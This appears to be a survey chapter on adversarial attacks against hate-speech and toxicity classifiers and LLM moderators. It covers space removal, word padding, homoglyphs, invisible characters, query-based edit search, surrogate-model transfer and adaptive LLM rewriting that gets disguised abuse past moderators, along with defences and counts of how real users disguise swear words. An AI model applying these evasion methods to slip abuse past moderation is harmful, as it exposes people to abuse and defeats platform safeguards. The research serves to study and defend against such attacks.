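Removing the spaces lowered every word model's score to 0.00 or 0.01, because each text became a single unknown token. The score then depended entirely on how the model classified that token. Hateful tweets made up only 6 to 32 percent of each dataset, so a model with no other evidence does best to predict "not hateful". If the models had classified the unknown token as hateful, they would have caught all the abuse written without spaces, but they would also have flagged every harmless text written that way.

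The character-based logistic regression fell only from 0.75 to 0.54, and adding spaces did not affect it. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the runs of characters at the beginnings and ends of words are especially informative. Those runs include a space, so removing the spaces eliminates them.

Adding words hurt both kinds of model and was the most damaging attack on the character models. Common English words lowered the character-based logistic regression's score from 0.75 to 0.48, and an attacker who knew the training data could lower it by only another 0.01. The same knowledge made more difference against the LSTM, lowering its score to 0.15 instead of 0.27. The effect of the attack also depended heavily on the model's training data. The same CNN+GRU design scored 0.64 under this attack when trained on racist and sexist tweets, and 0.18 when trained on the refugee tweets.

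This last result complicates the comparison between character and word models. Both character models worked on Wikipedia comments and all the word models worked on tweets, so some of the gap could come from this difference in data. The difference hardly matters for missing spaces, since a word model treats the joined words as one unknown token whatever the source. It matters more for typos and leetspeak, where the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model design and how much from the data.

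Added words barely affected the three-class logistic regression, which went from 0.50 to 0.48 with common words and to 0.45 with non-hateful ones. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its classes. About 77 percent of its tweets are offensive but not hateful, so a hateful tweet is most likely to be mistaken for an offensive one, and everyday words are not evidence of offensiveness. A CNN+GRU trained on the same tweets, with the two non-hateful classes merged, fell to 0.04, which fits this explanation. But the CNN+GRU is also a different kind of model, and nobody tested a three-class version of it.

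### Why retraining helped against padding but not missing spaces

For adversarial training, Gröndahl and colleagues doubled each training set by adding an altered copy of every text, hateful or not, with its original label. This worked well against added words on most of the two-class models. The LSTM's score recovered from 0.27 to 0.68, close to its original 0.70. Because the altered copies add words to hateful and ordinary texts alike, those words become much weaker evidence that a text is ordinary, and the model has to rely more on the rest of the text.

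A word model learns little from training on comments with the spaces removed. Training on "youareanidiot" adds one long word to its vocabulary, which helps only if somebody posts the same comment again. "Youareacompleteidiot" is still unknown. The word models' scores therefore stayed between 0.00 and 0.02, while the character models recovered completely because "idiot" still appears as five consecutive letters in the joined text. Split words are easier for a word model because there are only four ways to put a space inside "idiot", so training can cover many of the pieces. On these, the word models recovered to within 0.10 of their original scores.

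Character models also have a simpler defense. Gröndahl and colleagues deleted all spaces from the training data and from every text the model classified, so both spacing attacks have no effect. This lowered the two models' scores by 0.01 and 0.03.

Word models need software that restores missing spaces. In *TSAR*, a master's project, Khieu (2019) rebuilt the seven combinations and ran a program that guesses where the spaces belong. This raised the word models' scores from about 0.00 to between 0.40 and 0.68, compared with 0.44 to 0.78 on unaltered text. In *No "Love" Lost*, the published version, Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020) conclude that classifiers can be protected without much retraining. That conclusion is fair for missing spaces, at least in English text whose words are in a dictionary.

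The recovery from padding probably overstates how well adversarial training works, because the padding in the training copies came from the same word lists as the padding in the attack. In research on spam filters, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, added words typical of legitimate mail to half the spam in a filter's training data. Ten words per message were enough to undo much of the damage from 500 such words in later spam. With 30 or more, the added words began to count as signs of spam. But they warn that this works only while spammers keep using the same words. An attacker who switches to a new list regains the advantage until the filter is retrained.

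### The "love" attack

A model might treat the unknown token as hateful, so Gröndahl and colleagues added "love" to the joined-up text to give it one friendly word the model would recognize.

Their paper's two results tables disagree about the starting scores of four of the seven classifiers, so both are shown here.

| Classifier and data | Unaltered, main table | Unaltered, "love" table | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, "love" added |
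|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| CNN+GRU, merged Davidson tweets | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, refugee tweets | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

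The caption of the "love" table also calls its figures averages over both classes, which can't be right. A classifier that misses every hateful text still gets ordinary texts right, so its average would be well above zero. Pajola reprints the table with the main table's starting scores and labels the figures F1 for the hateful class. The scores under attack are the same in both versions, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

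Adding "love" had little effect on the word and character models. Removing the spaces had already broken the word models, and the extra word lowered the character models' scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. It made a difference on Perspective, where six of the nine phrases still scored 0.51, above the 0.40 limit, when only the spaces were removed.

Wunderlin found in 2022 that missing spaces could still defeat a more modern design. HateMonitors, a German classifier from 2019, turns text into numbers with two pretrained multilingual models, one of them BERT, and splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. It flagged 454 of 2,550 unaltered posts as hateful or offensive. Without spaces it flagged 23, and with "Liebe" added it flagged 11, none of which were hateful. Splitting words into pieces did not prevent the drop, though the classifier was already weak, with an F1 of 0.25 on the unaltered posts.

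Khieu inserted "love" without changing the spaces and reported large drops, such as 0.70 to 0.14 for the LSTM. These figures closely match the original results for 10 to 50 non-hateful words, but they do not independently confirm them, because Khieu chose the attack settings that best reproduced the earlier paper's results.

### Should harmless words ever cancel abuse?

Gröndahl and colleagues think that padding exposes a mistake in how researchers set up the whole task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

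1. A text is hateful if it contains hateful material, however much other material surrounds it.
2. Adding hateful material to an ordinary text therefore makes it hateful, but adding ordinary material to a hateful text does not make it ordinary.
3. A classifier goes by which class the text as a whole resembles more, so it lets either kind of addition count against the other.
4. An attacker can therefore outweigh any hateful passage by adding enough ordinary text.

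They conclude that the task calls for detection, which looks for the presence of something, and that classification goes wrong because it measures prevalence.

The third premise accurately describes what these seven models had learned, but it is too strong as a claim about classifiers in general. After adversarial training, the same LSTM's scores barely changed in response to the kind of padding it had been trained on. Extra words can't lower the score of a model that adds up word weights and allows none of them to be negative. Even without these defences, a single word can outweigh the friendly words around it. When Gröndahl and colleagues put a curse word into "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82.

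In a small test, Pajola trained classifiers made of 100 decision trees on Wikipedia comments and varied how many words each tree could check for in a row. With one check per tree, adding common words had no effect, but the classifier was the least accurate on normal text. Deeper trees were more accurate and more vulnerable. One plausible reason is that 100 single-check trees can use at most 100 words, presumably mostly strong signs of abuse. Trees five checks deep can use up to 3,100 words across their branches, so they can include many everyday words that help on normal text and that an attacker can add.

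The first two premises run into trouble when the added words are about the abuse. Take "you are an idiot" and surround it with harmless words:

- **Quotation:** "My teacher told me 'you are an idiot' in front of the whole class."
- **Apology:** "You are an idiot. Sorry, that was unfair and I take it back."
- **Counter-speech:** "Please stop saying 'you are an idiot' to people who ask for help."

All three contain the full insult, but few readers would call the first or the last abusive. The apology is less clear because the writer did post the insult, but it is surely milder than the insult alone. In each case the extra words tell the reader who said the insult or what the writer thinks of it, which fifty random words from a book would not do.

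So the argument holds in a narrower form. Harmless words should not lower the score of abuse if they have no bearing on it. The classifiers in the experiment fail even this narrower standard, but it is also harder to build into a program, which would have to work out whether the extra words bear on the abuse.

Pajola gives an example where even this is not enough. Perspective gave 0.95 to a statement that "he" wants to kill all the Jews, and 0.92 to the same statement about Hitler. A reader needs outside knowledge to recognize the second as history. Pajola suggests having people label texts without using such knowledge, so that both would count as hateful. This would make the labels consistent but cause history lessons to be flagged. Counter-speech causes similar errors in practice. Wunderlin found that HateMonitors seemed to rely on words like "Nazi" and "Muslims" combined with profanity,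 and that it wrongly labeled several emotional replies to hate as hate speech.

### Keywords and anomalies

Gröndahl and colleagues propose going back to keywords as one remedy. A program that looks only for hateful words is immune to padding because it ignores everything else. But such words are poor evidence of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary, then had people label a sample. Of the 24,783 labeled tweets, only 1,430, or about 6 percent, were hate speech. Keywords work much better for a site that wants to catch any offensive language, since 83 percent of the tweets were either hateful or offensive.

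A keyword list also misses misspelled words and abuse that uses none of the listed words. Gröndahl and colleagues advise future researchers to try ignoring single curse words, because these cause so many false alarms. A keyword list that followed this advice would have to leave out some of the most common words in abusive comments.

Jorgensen and colleagues trained a logistic regression filter only on words typical of spam. Adding harmless words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3 percent of spam, whereas the ordinary version caught 98.6 percent before any attack. Words typical of legitimate mail evidently help a filter decide doubtful cases, but attackers can exploit their influence by adding them to spam.

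They also proposed anomaly detection, which treats hate speech as an unusual variant of ordinary speech, but did not build such a detector. It would probably flag a comment without spaces, which looks nothing like normal writing. But adding common words makes a text as a whole look more ordinary, so padding could also get hate speech past a detector that judges the whole text. Names, dialect and technical terms are also unusual without being hateful, and abuse may not be an anomaly on a page where it is common.

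Khieu used a version of the idea against inserted words, with a program that flags words that break the grammar of a sentence and deletes those with a neutral or positive meaning. When the inserted word was "love", this brought all seven models back to within 0.05 of their original scores. But the program only catches words that break the grammar, so a friendly, grammatical sentence should get past it. Khieu also warns that it can cause false alarms on neutral text, and recommends first identifying which attack, if any, someone has used.

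### Scoring a text in segments

A more direct way to check whether a text contains anything toxic is to cut it into segments, score each one and keep the highest score. In the averaging classifier from the earlier example, "you are an idiot" scores 0.88, and adding eight pleasant words lowers the score to 0.34. If the program scores the two parts separately, the insult gets 0.88 and the pleasant words get 0.12. The highest score stays at 0.88 however many pleasant segments follow. Averaging the two segment scores would give 0.50, so the pleasant words would again lower the result.

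Jorgensen and colleagues built a spam filter on this principle. If the segments have spam probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the filter calculates the probability that at least one is spam:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

They tested it on 36,674 emails, adding up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail to half the spam. They set each filter so that 90 percent of the messages it flagged were spam, then measured recall, the share of all spam it caught. Recall fell from 0.986 to 0.567 for an ordinary logistic regression. For naive Bayes, another common type of filter, it fell to 0.500, so nearly all the altered spam got through.

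How well segmenting worked depended on how the filter divided each message. Splitting messages in half gave a recall of 0.673 under attack, which fell to 0.506 when the researchers scattered the added words through the message. It worked far better to sort the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, based on how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. The attack then lowered recall only from 0.963 to 0.927, because the added words went into the legitimate-looking group wherever the spammer put them. This method suits spam better than abuse, because it discards the word order that distinguishes an insult from a complaint about one.

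In *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of combining segments, all using BERT. They grouped tweets into sets of two to eight and counted a set as offensive if any tweet in it was. Averaging the tweets' scores gave an F1 of 0.666, and taking the highest gave 0.755. A model that read the whole set as one text reached 0.746, close enough to 0.755 that the difference could be chance. That model was trained on sets labeled by the same rule, so a classifier can apparently learn to detect whether any part of a text is offensive when trained on such labels. No attacker chose the harmless tweets to fool the model, so these results don't show how well either method would withstand deliberate padding.

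Some researchers already take the highest segment score because BERT-type models can read only about 500 tokens at once. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) scores long peer review comments in overlapping windows of 510 tokens and keeps the highest toxicity score. Because the windows overlap, any passage of up to 254 tokens fits entirely within at least one of them. This would do little to defend against padding, because a 510-token window has room for a short insult and hundreds of harmless words.

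Shorter segments leave less room for padding but produce more false alarms, because each segment is another chance to be wrong. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three small language models with seven or eight billion parameters. When asked to find the harmful sentences in a long list, the models missed more of them as the number of harmless sentences grew. When they judged one short text at a time, they caught 94 to 98 percent of the toxic Wikipedia comments, but only 28 to 47 percent of the comments they flagged were toxic.

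Those figures imply that even the most precise of the three, Qwen2.5, flagged about 13 percent of harmless texts. If a site applied it to each sentence of a harmless ten-sentence comment and kept the highest score, it would flag the comment 74 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. Errors within one comment are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a site would still need a much stricter threshold for segments than for whole texts.

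Cutting up a text can also separate an insult from the words that change its meaning. If "You are an idiot" and "Sorry, I take it back" are separate segments, the apology can't affect the highest score. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) describes a method that handles one such case, negation. The method splits a sentence into negated and other segments and scores each. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the method subtracts the score from 1, so that 0.932 becomes 0.068. It then takes a weighted average of all the segment scores. A denial can therefore lower the average, but so can padding, unless harmless segments get very little weight.

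## Attacks on fine-tuned transformers

BERT came out in October 2018, two months after Gröndahl and colleagues published their attacks, so their seven classifiers include no fine-tuned transformer. Researchers had good reason to expect such models to hold up better, because BERT is trained on billions of words of ordinary text before it is fine-tuned on labeled examples, and it interprets each token using the tokens around it. In later tests, BERT and its successors were usually harder to fool than simple word models. But their advantage was moderate against disguised words, and an attacker who could keep trying edits still got most abusive texts past them.

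### Disguised words and repeated phrases

Kurita and colleagues ran the same attack on BERT and three older designs. One was a logistic regression on words, and the other two were LSTMs that took pretrained word representations as input. The fastText version built each word's representation from its character n-grams, and the ELMo version also used the surrounding words.

The attack relied on the list of toxic words that they had drawn from public comments, and it never queried the classifiers. Whenever a comment contained a listed word, the program picked one of three disguises at random:

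- It shuffled the inner letters in groups of three, which can turn "idiot" into "idoit".
- It replaced letters with homoglyphs, each with a probability of 20 percent. A five-letter word therefore came through unchanged about a third of the time.
- It substituted the most similarly spelled word in a dictionary, if one was close enough.

The program also added distractors, a form of benign word insertion. It split each comment at a random point and repeated the longest run of harmless words in each part. The added words therefore matched the comment's topic and vocabulary.

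The table gives recall before and after the full attack, on Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw 2018 dataset and on tweets from OffensEval 2019.

| Classifier | Jigsaw 2018 | Change | OffensEval 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 → 0.344 | −58% | 0.621 → 0.246 | −60% |
| fastText | 0.902 → 0.485 | −46% | 0.633 → 0.350 | −45% |
| ELMo | 0.887 → 0.569 | −36% | 0.596 → 0.350 | −41% |
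| BERT | 0.914 → 0.597 | −35% | 0.721 → 0.342 | −53% |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT lost much less of its recall than the logistic regression did, but only slightly less than ELMo. On the tweets, BERT's recall was well above every other model's before the attack but about the same as fastText's and ELMo's afterward. The remaining gap of 0.008 amounts to about two tweets, because the test set has only 860 tweets and most of them are harmless.

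The paper gives BERT's recall under the full attack on Jigsaw as 0.597 in one table and 0.604 in another. The researchers' own modified model also scored 0.597, so one number may be a copying mistake. Depending on which figure is correct, the attack reduced BERT's recall by 34 or 35 percent.

In separate tests on Wikipedia comments, disguised words caused nearly all of the damage. They reduced BERT's recall by 33 percent, while distractors reduced it by less than 4 percent. On the tweets, disguised words reduced recall by 57 percent and distractors by 10 percent. Disguised words alone reduced recall on the tweets slightly more than the full attack did, but the difference is fewer than ten tweets and is probably due to chance.

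Kurita and colleagues attribute BERT's loss of recall to its subword tokenizer. When a disguised word is split into fragments, what BERT learned about the word during pretraining no longer applies, and the model can detect the insult only from the rest of the comment. The attack could have been stronger, because the list of words to disguise omitted some obvious swear words. Training BERT on similarly altered comments recovered only part of the lost recall.

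### Searching for an edit that works

An attacker who can see scores doesn't have to edit blindly. DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues published in 2018, and TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues published the following year, are two common programs for finding good edits. In outline, such a program works like this:

1. It submits the text and records the score.
2. It removes or masks each word in turn and resubmits the text. The words whose absence lowers the score most are the most influential.
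3. It tries several changes to the most influential word and keeps the one that lowers the score most.
4. It moves on to the next word, and stops when the label flips or no words are left.

In the averaging classifier from the earlier example, "you are an idiot" scores 0.88. Removing "idiot" lowers the score to 0.27, while removing any other word raises it to 0.95, so the program edits "idiot" first. This ranking takes five queries, one for the full text and one for each word. For a 50-word comment it takes 51, and it usually accounts for most of the attack's queries.

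DeepWordBug changes only characters, by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting them. TextBugger first looks for the most influential sentences, then chooses between a typo and a word of similar meaning for each important word. In a white-box attack, TextBugger can calculate each word's influence from the model's parameters instead of submitting test inputs to the classifier.

### Edits that readers cannot see

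Boucher and colleagues used a different search method to find edits that leave a text looking the same. They allowed up to five edits per sentence, all of one kind: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings or deletions. Reorderings use control characters, intended for mixing scripts such as Hebrew and English, to display characters in a different order from the one in which they are stored. Deletions add stray letters that are erased on display, as in the edit that hid "You are a coward and a fool" from a classifier. The program started with 32 random sets of edits and combined them for up to ten rounds, keeping the most effective.

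On 250 toxic Wikipedia sentences, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions lowered the performance of an IBM toxicity classifier by up to 75 percent. Invisible characters had no effect. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenizer probably discards them before the model processes the text.

Their tests on other tasks support this explanation. Invisible characters had no effect on a BERT model that finds names or on an emotion detector built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. But they lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's standard preprocessing strips such characters out, whereas RoBERTa's tokenizer works from bytes and keeps them. RoBERTa was vulnerable even though it is newer and had far more pretraining. Stripping control characters does not defend against deletions, because the stray letter stays in the middle of the word.

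Hiding a model's probabilities from the attacker may not help much either. The program forced RoBERTa to give a particular wrong answer up to 80.0 percent of the time when it had access to the probabilities, and up to 79.6 percent when it had only the predicted label. Boucher and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on a toxicity classifier.

Kahu and Ahuja reported that older toxicity classifiers were also vulnerable to invisible characters. In experiments that probably date from 2019, they tested Perspective and HateSonar (a logistic regression trained on the Davidson tweets), but no fine-tuned transformers. They put five invisible characters between each pair of letters in the most toxic word, because a single one was not enough. This moved 46.9 percent of the tweets out of Perspective's toxic range and 40.6 percent out of HateSonar's.

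Homoglyphs, called leetspeak in the paper, moved 57.2 percent of the tweets on Perspective and 47.7 percent on HateSonar. Replacing spaces with underscores moved 78.5 and 67.2 percent, respectively. HateSonar's lower figures are weak evidence that it was more robust, because the attack used Perspective's scores to choose which words to alter. For edits to particular words, those may not have been the words that mattered most to HateSonar.

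### Attacks on detectors of machine-written hate

More recently, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the search programs on hate speech written by large language models (LLMs). In *HATEBENCH*, they had six LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write about 34 identity groups, and labeled 7,838 of the resulting texts by hand. They then attacked Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate, a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on tweets. TweetHate had been the most accurate of eight detectors on the unaltered texts.

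The attacks started from 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had caught. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries per text.

| Attack | What it changes | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | letters | 78%, 126 | 73%, 100 | 76%, 82 |
| TextBugger | letters and words | 85%, 194 | 83%, 137 | 78%, 131 |
| PWWS | words, using a thesaurus | 93%, 504 | 90%, 456 | 88%, 457 |
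| TextFooler | words, using similar meanings | 97%, 329 | 97%, 222 | 98%, 207 |
| LLM paraphrase | the whole text | 82%, 19 | 94%, 11 | 83%, 17 |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa was not clearly more robust to misspellings than Perspective. With 120 texts, chance can move a success rate by about eight points, so the three DeepWordBug results are practically the same.

Replacing whole words worked better than misspelling them, but it can also change what a text says. TextFooler often replaced the name of the targeted group, so the result may no longer attack anyone in particular. When Shen and colleagues prevented it from changing those names, it still succeeded 85 percent of the time on Perspective and about 95 percent on the other two classifiers. Paraphrasing needed the fewest queries, but Shen and colleagues judged only 35 to 44 percent of the paraphrases to be as hateful as the original, compared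 with 71 to 100 percent for the other attacks.

A person on a comment page would struggle to make 82 queries, let alone 504. Every query would be a post, and the site would be receiving dozens of nearly identical ones. Shen and colleagues suggest watching for exactly that pattern. They also tried a way around it, which is to copy the detector:

1. They had the target detector label thousands of texts and used about 5,800 of them to train a surrogate, either BERT or RoBERTa.
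2. They ran TextFooler on the surrogate until its own label flipped.
3. They sent only the finished text to the target.

With a RoBERTa surrogate, 47 percent of the attacks worked on Perspective, 33 percent on Moderation and 50 percent on TweetHate. With a BERT surrogate, the figures were 38, 25 and 21 percent. The choice of surrogate mattered most for TweetHate, probably because it is also a RoBERTa model and so splits text into tokens the same way as the RoBERTa surrogate.

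Shen and colleagues count this as one query per text, which leaves out the 5,800 queries used for training. Those queries would be enough to attack about 18 texts directly with TextFooler, which averages 329 queries per text on Perspective. Copying the detector therefore saves queries only for someone who plans to post many abusive texts and can accept a lower success rate.

### Language models as moderators

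Some platforms now describe their rules in a prompt and ask an LLM whether to block each post, instead of training a classifier on labeled examples. These LLMs are far larger than BERT and can often decode a strange spelling when asked to. The two most recent tests, both from 2026 and on Chinese text, got very different results because one used fixed edits and the other let the attacker adapt.

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to disguise the Chinese characters in 980 texts. Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts, so they either wrote the parts as separate characters, like writing "W" as "VV", or replaced parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two readers could still identify the original character 99 percent of the time.

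The tests covered twelve models: GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3.6-Plus, and Intern-S1-Pro and S2 Preview. Across all twelve, the disguises raised the share of harmful texts that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points. They also raised the rate of false alarms on other texts by 4.7 points, so the models did not simply become more lenient.

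The models kept only 75.7 percent of their originally correct decisions, but this figure exaggerates the harm because many wrong decisions also became right. On a smaller, balanced part of the data, the models chose the correct label out of four for about 65 percent of the unaltered texts. If that rate held across all the data, they lost about 16 points of accuracy on some texts and gained about 11 on others, for the net drop of 5 points that the paper reports. The labels were also hard to agree on. Two human annotators' agreement, before they settled their differences, was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

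As with BERT, the effect depended on which words the program disguised. The models kept 77.3 percent of their correct decisions when it disguised only the words that made a text harmful or harmless, and 81.6 percent when it disguised only the surrounding words. Disguising both lowered the figure to 68.3 percent and raised the miss rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Symbols from other scripts caused more errors than separated parts when the models received text, but slightly fewer when they received an image of the text. An image preserves the symbols' resemblance to the characters they replace, which a tokenizer discards. Warning the models in the prompt that the text might be disguised raised the share of correct decisions they kept under attack by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

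In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a moderator's feedback to improve the attack. They collected 5,002 disguised posts that had slipped past the filters of Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts fall into five categories: abuse, pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising. An LLM rewrote small groups of similar posts according to a shared strategy. The moderator blocked or passed each version and gave its reasons, and another prompt checked whether the harmful meaning remained. The attacking LLM then revised the strategy and kept the revision only if it worked better on the group as a whole.

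The table shows the percentage of posts that each moderator missed before rewriting and after twelve rounds of it. The figures after rewriting include only posts that kept their meaning according to the check.

| Moderator | All posts, before | All posts, after | Abuse only, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 |
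| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 |

Abuse was the hardest category to hide. On average, 62.5 percent of attacks in this category went undetected, compared with 91.7 percent for pornography. Jian and colleagues think that coded wording is easier to come up with in the categories where attacks worked best. An advertiser can hint at a product in many ways, but an insult usually has to be recognizable to the person it targets.

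These results suggest that disguised abuse can get past LLMs, but they are not miss rates for ordinary abuse. All the posts had already evaded a platform's filter, which explains much of the first column. The rewriting could also use metaphors and euphemisms, so the increase reflects much more than altered spelling. The attacker also received the moderator's written reasons, which few platforms would give to a user. However, most of the increase came in the early rounds, so a patient person might not need all twelve.

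The rewritten posts also evaded moderation models that the attacker had never queried. In trials with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49 to 55 percent of the posts optimized against one model got past another, so the three models evidently share many weaknesses.

### Did pretraining and scale help?

Pretraining may help most clearly against padding. When Kurita and colleagues added distractors to Wikipedia comments, BERT lost under 4 percent of its recall, whereas adding common words reduced the F1 of Gröndahl and colleagues' character-based classifiers by a third. But the distractors were phrases repeated from the same comment, which probably carry less evidence of harmlessness than the 10 to 50 new words that Gröndahl and colleagues added. Kurita and colleagues also did not test distractors alone on the logistic regression, fastText or ELMo, so nobody has measured how much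 of BERT's resistance comes from pretraining.

Pretraining helped less against disguised words, and how much it helped depended on the data. BERT did slightly better than ELMo on Wikipedia comments but worse on tweets. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT also depends on the data. In white-box tests by Furniturewala and Zubiaga, the attack worked on RoBERTa less than half as often as on BERT with online comments, but with machine-written statements about minority groups the success rates were 61 and 69 percent.

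Larger models seem to resist adaptive rewriting better. Jian and colleagues also ran their attack on three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with and without extra training on 5,000 real moderation decisions. On average, the small models missed 95.3 percent of the rewritten abuse, while the seven large models missed 62.5 percent. The extra training made almost no difference. The small models were also older, so some of the gap could come from the large models' better training methods rather than their size.

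No published test compares BERT with models like GPT-5.5 under the same attack. A large LLM would plausibly recognize "idiiot" more reliably than BERT does, since the disguises in *SinoGlyphBench* had only a modest effect. But those disguises were in Chinese and followed fixed rules that did not adapt to a model's answers.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The table shows why comparing percentages across these papers is not a reliable way to judge which model is safer.

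| Test | What the attacker sees | Changes allowed | Texts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, BERT on Jigsaw | nothing | disguised words, repeated phrases | all toxic comments | recall down 35% |
| Kahu and Ahuja, Perspective | scores, about one query per word | swapped letters in two words | all tweets, toxic or not | 31% |
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga, RoBERTa on Jigsaw | internal parameters | replaced words | all comments, mostly harmless | 33% |
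| Shen and colleagues, TweetHate with DeepWordBug | scores, 82 queries on average | altered letters | 120 texts that three detectors had caught | 76% |
| Jian and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | decisions and reasons, 12 rounds | any rewording | all disguised posts | 73% |

Two of the rows concern RoBERTa classifiers. The attacker with full access to the model succeeded 33 percent of the time, and the one who saw only scores succeeded 76 percent of the time. These rates don't show that knowing more about a model makes it harder to attack, because the training data, test texts and permitted edits all differ. Also, most of the successes with full access made the classifier label harmless comments as toxic.

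The choice of denominator can also distort these figures. The 73 percent for GPT-5.5 includes posts that it had missed before anyone rewrote them. An attack success rate normally excludes such posts. Without them, the figure could be as low as 61 percent, which is the 41.4-point increase divided by the 68.3 percent of posts that GPT-5.5 originally caught. The usual calculation would raise Kahu and Ahuja's figure, because their total includes tweets that Perspective never rated as toxic and so could not count as successes.

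Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the classifier's threshold. Lowering a comment's toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.60 succeeds at Kahu and Ahuja's threshold of 0.66 but fails at 0.5. An LLM moderator often has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its prompt has a similar effect. Jian and colleagues told their moderators, at least for advertising, to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. A stricter prompt would presumably have caught more of the rewritten posts and blocked more harmless ones, but the researchers did not measure false alarms.

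Even within a single experiment, the choice of attacker can affect the miss rate more than the choice of target. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the posts, the seven large moderators missed between 73 and 89 percent of them. When Jian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and changed the attacker, the miss rate fell from 73 percent to 40 percent with Qwen3-32B and to 12 percent with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is the more capable model, but it mostly refused to rewrite the posts or produced versions that no longer broke the rules.

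## How real users disguise abusive words

Apart from the posts that Jian and colleagues collected from Chinese platforms, researchers made nearly all the altered texts so far, either with programs or by hand. Tests on such texts can expose a weakness in a classifier, but they don't show what people type to get an insult past a filter, or how many people try. To find out, researchers have read users' posts on moderated sites and collected misspellings from millions of comments.

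### Why people alter a word

People misspell insults for reasons other than avoiding a filter. Laboreiro's doctoral thesis, *Noise reduction and normalization of microblogging messages* (University of Porto, 2018), lists several. Some writers put an asterisk in a swear word out of politeness, or to keep it from children. Others stretch a word for emphasis ("stuuupid"), spell it the way they pronounce it, or shorten it to save typing. A respelling can also be a joke at someone's expense, such as "Micro$oft", which associates the company with money. Leetspeak can show that the writer belongs to a group, though *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) repeats a hypothesis that it began when early hackers replaced letters with digits to keep their pages out of keyword searches.

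The spelling alone rarely shows why someone wrote a word in an unusual way. A user who writes "id*ot" may be dodging a filter, being polite, or both, and "idoit" may just be a typo. Laboreiro writes that only the writer can say what they intended, and therefore counts every unusual spelling of a swear word as deliberate. Such counts include spellings that had nothing to do with a filter. An asterisk hides a word from a classifier equally well whether the writer meant to be polite or to evade a filter.

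### Swearing on a filtered sports forum

The most detailed count comes from SAPO Desporto, a Portuguese sports news site. Its filter rejected any comment that contained one of 252 listed words or strings, but swearing was still a problem, so the company asked for help. *What We Can Learn from Looking at Profanity* (Laboreiro and Oliveira, 2014) first reported the study, and Laboreiro's thesis gives slightly revised figures.

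The researchers drew 2,500 comments at random from about 771,000 posted between April 2011 and February 2013, and annotators marked every swear word. They found 783 swear words in 560 comments, 544 of them with altered spellings. The table sorts those 544 by how the writer altered them.

| Change | Words |
|---|---|
| One letter replaced by another | 111 |
| A letter repeated | 83 |
| Punctuation added | 40 |
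| A digit used as a letter | 39 |
| An accent added | 38 |
| A pun | 35 |
| The word joined to another word | 29 |
| A symbol used as a letter | 24 |
| A space added | 21 |
| Some other single change | 34 |
| Two or more kinds of change | 90 |

Five out of six writers used only one kind of change to disguise a word. When they replaced one letter with another, they usually preserved the sound, most often by writing "k" for "c". Digits and symbols, the classic forms of leetspeak, were the only change in just 63 of the words. Repeating a letter was more common, and one writer typed the same letter 53 extra times.

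Of the 289 different disguises, 80 percent occurred only once. A site that added every disguise it found to its list would therefore catch a few popular ones (the most common appeared 29 times) but keep missing new ones.

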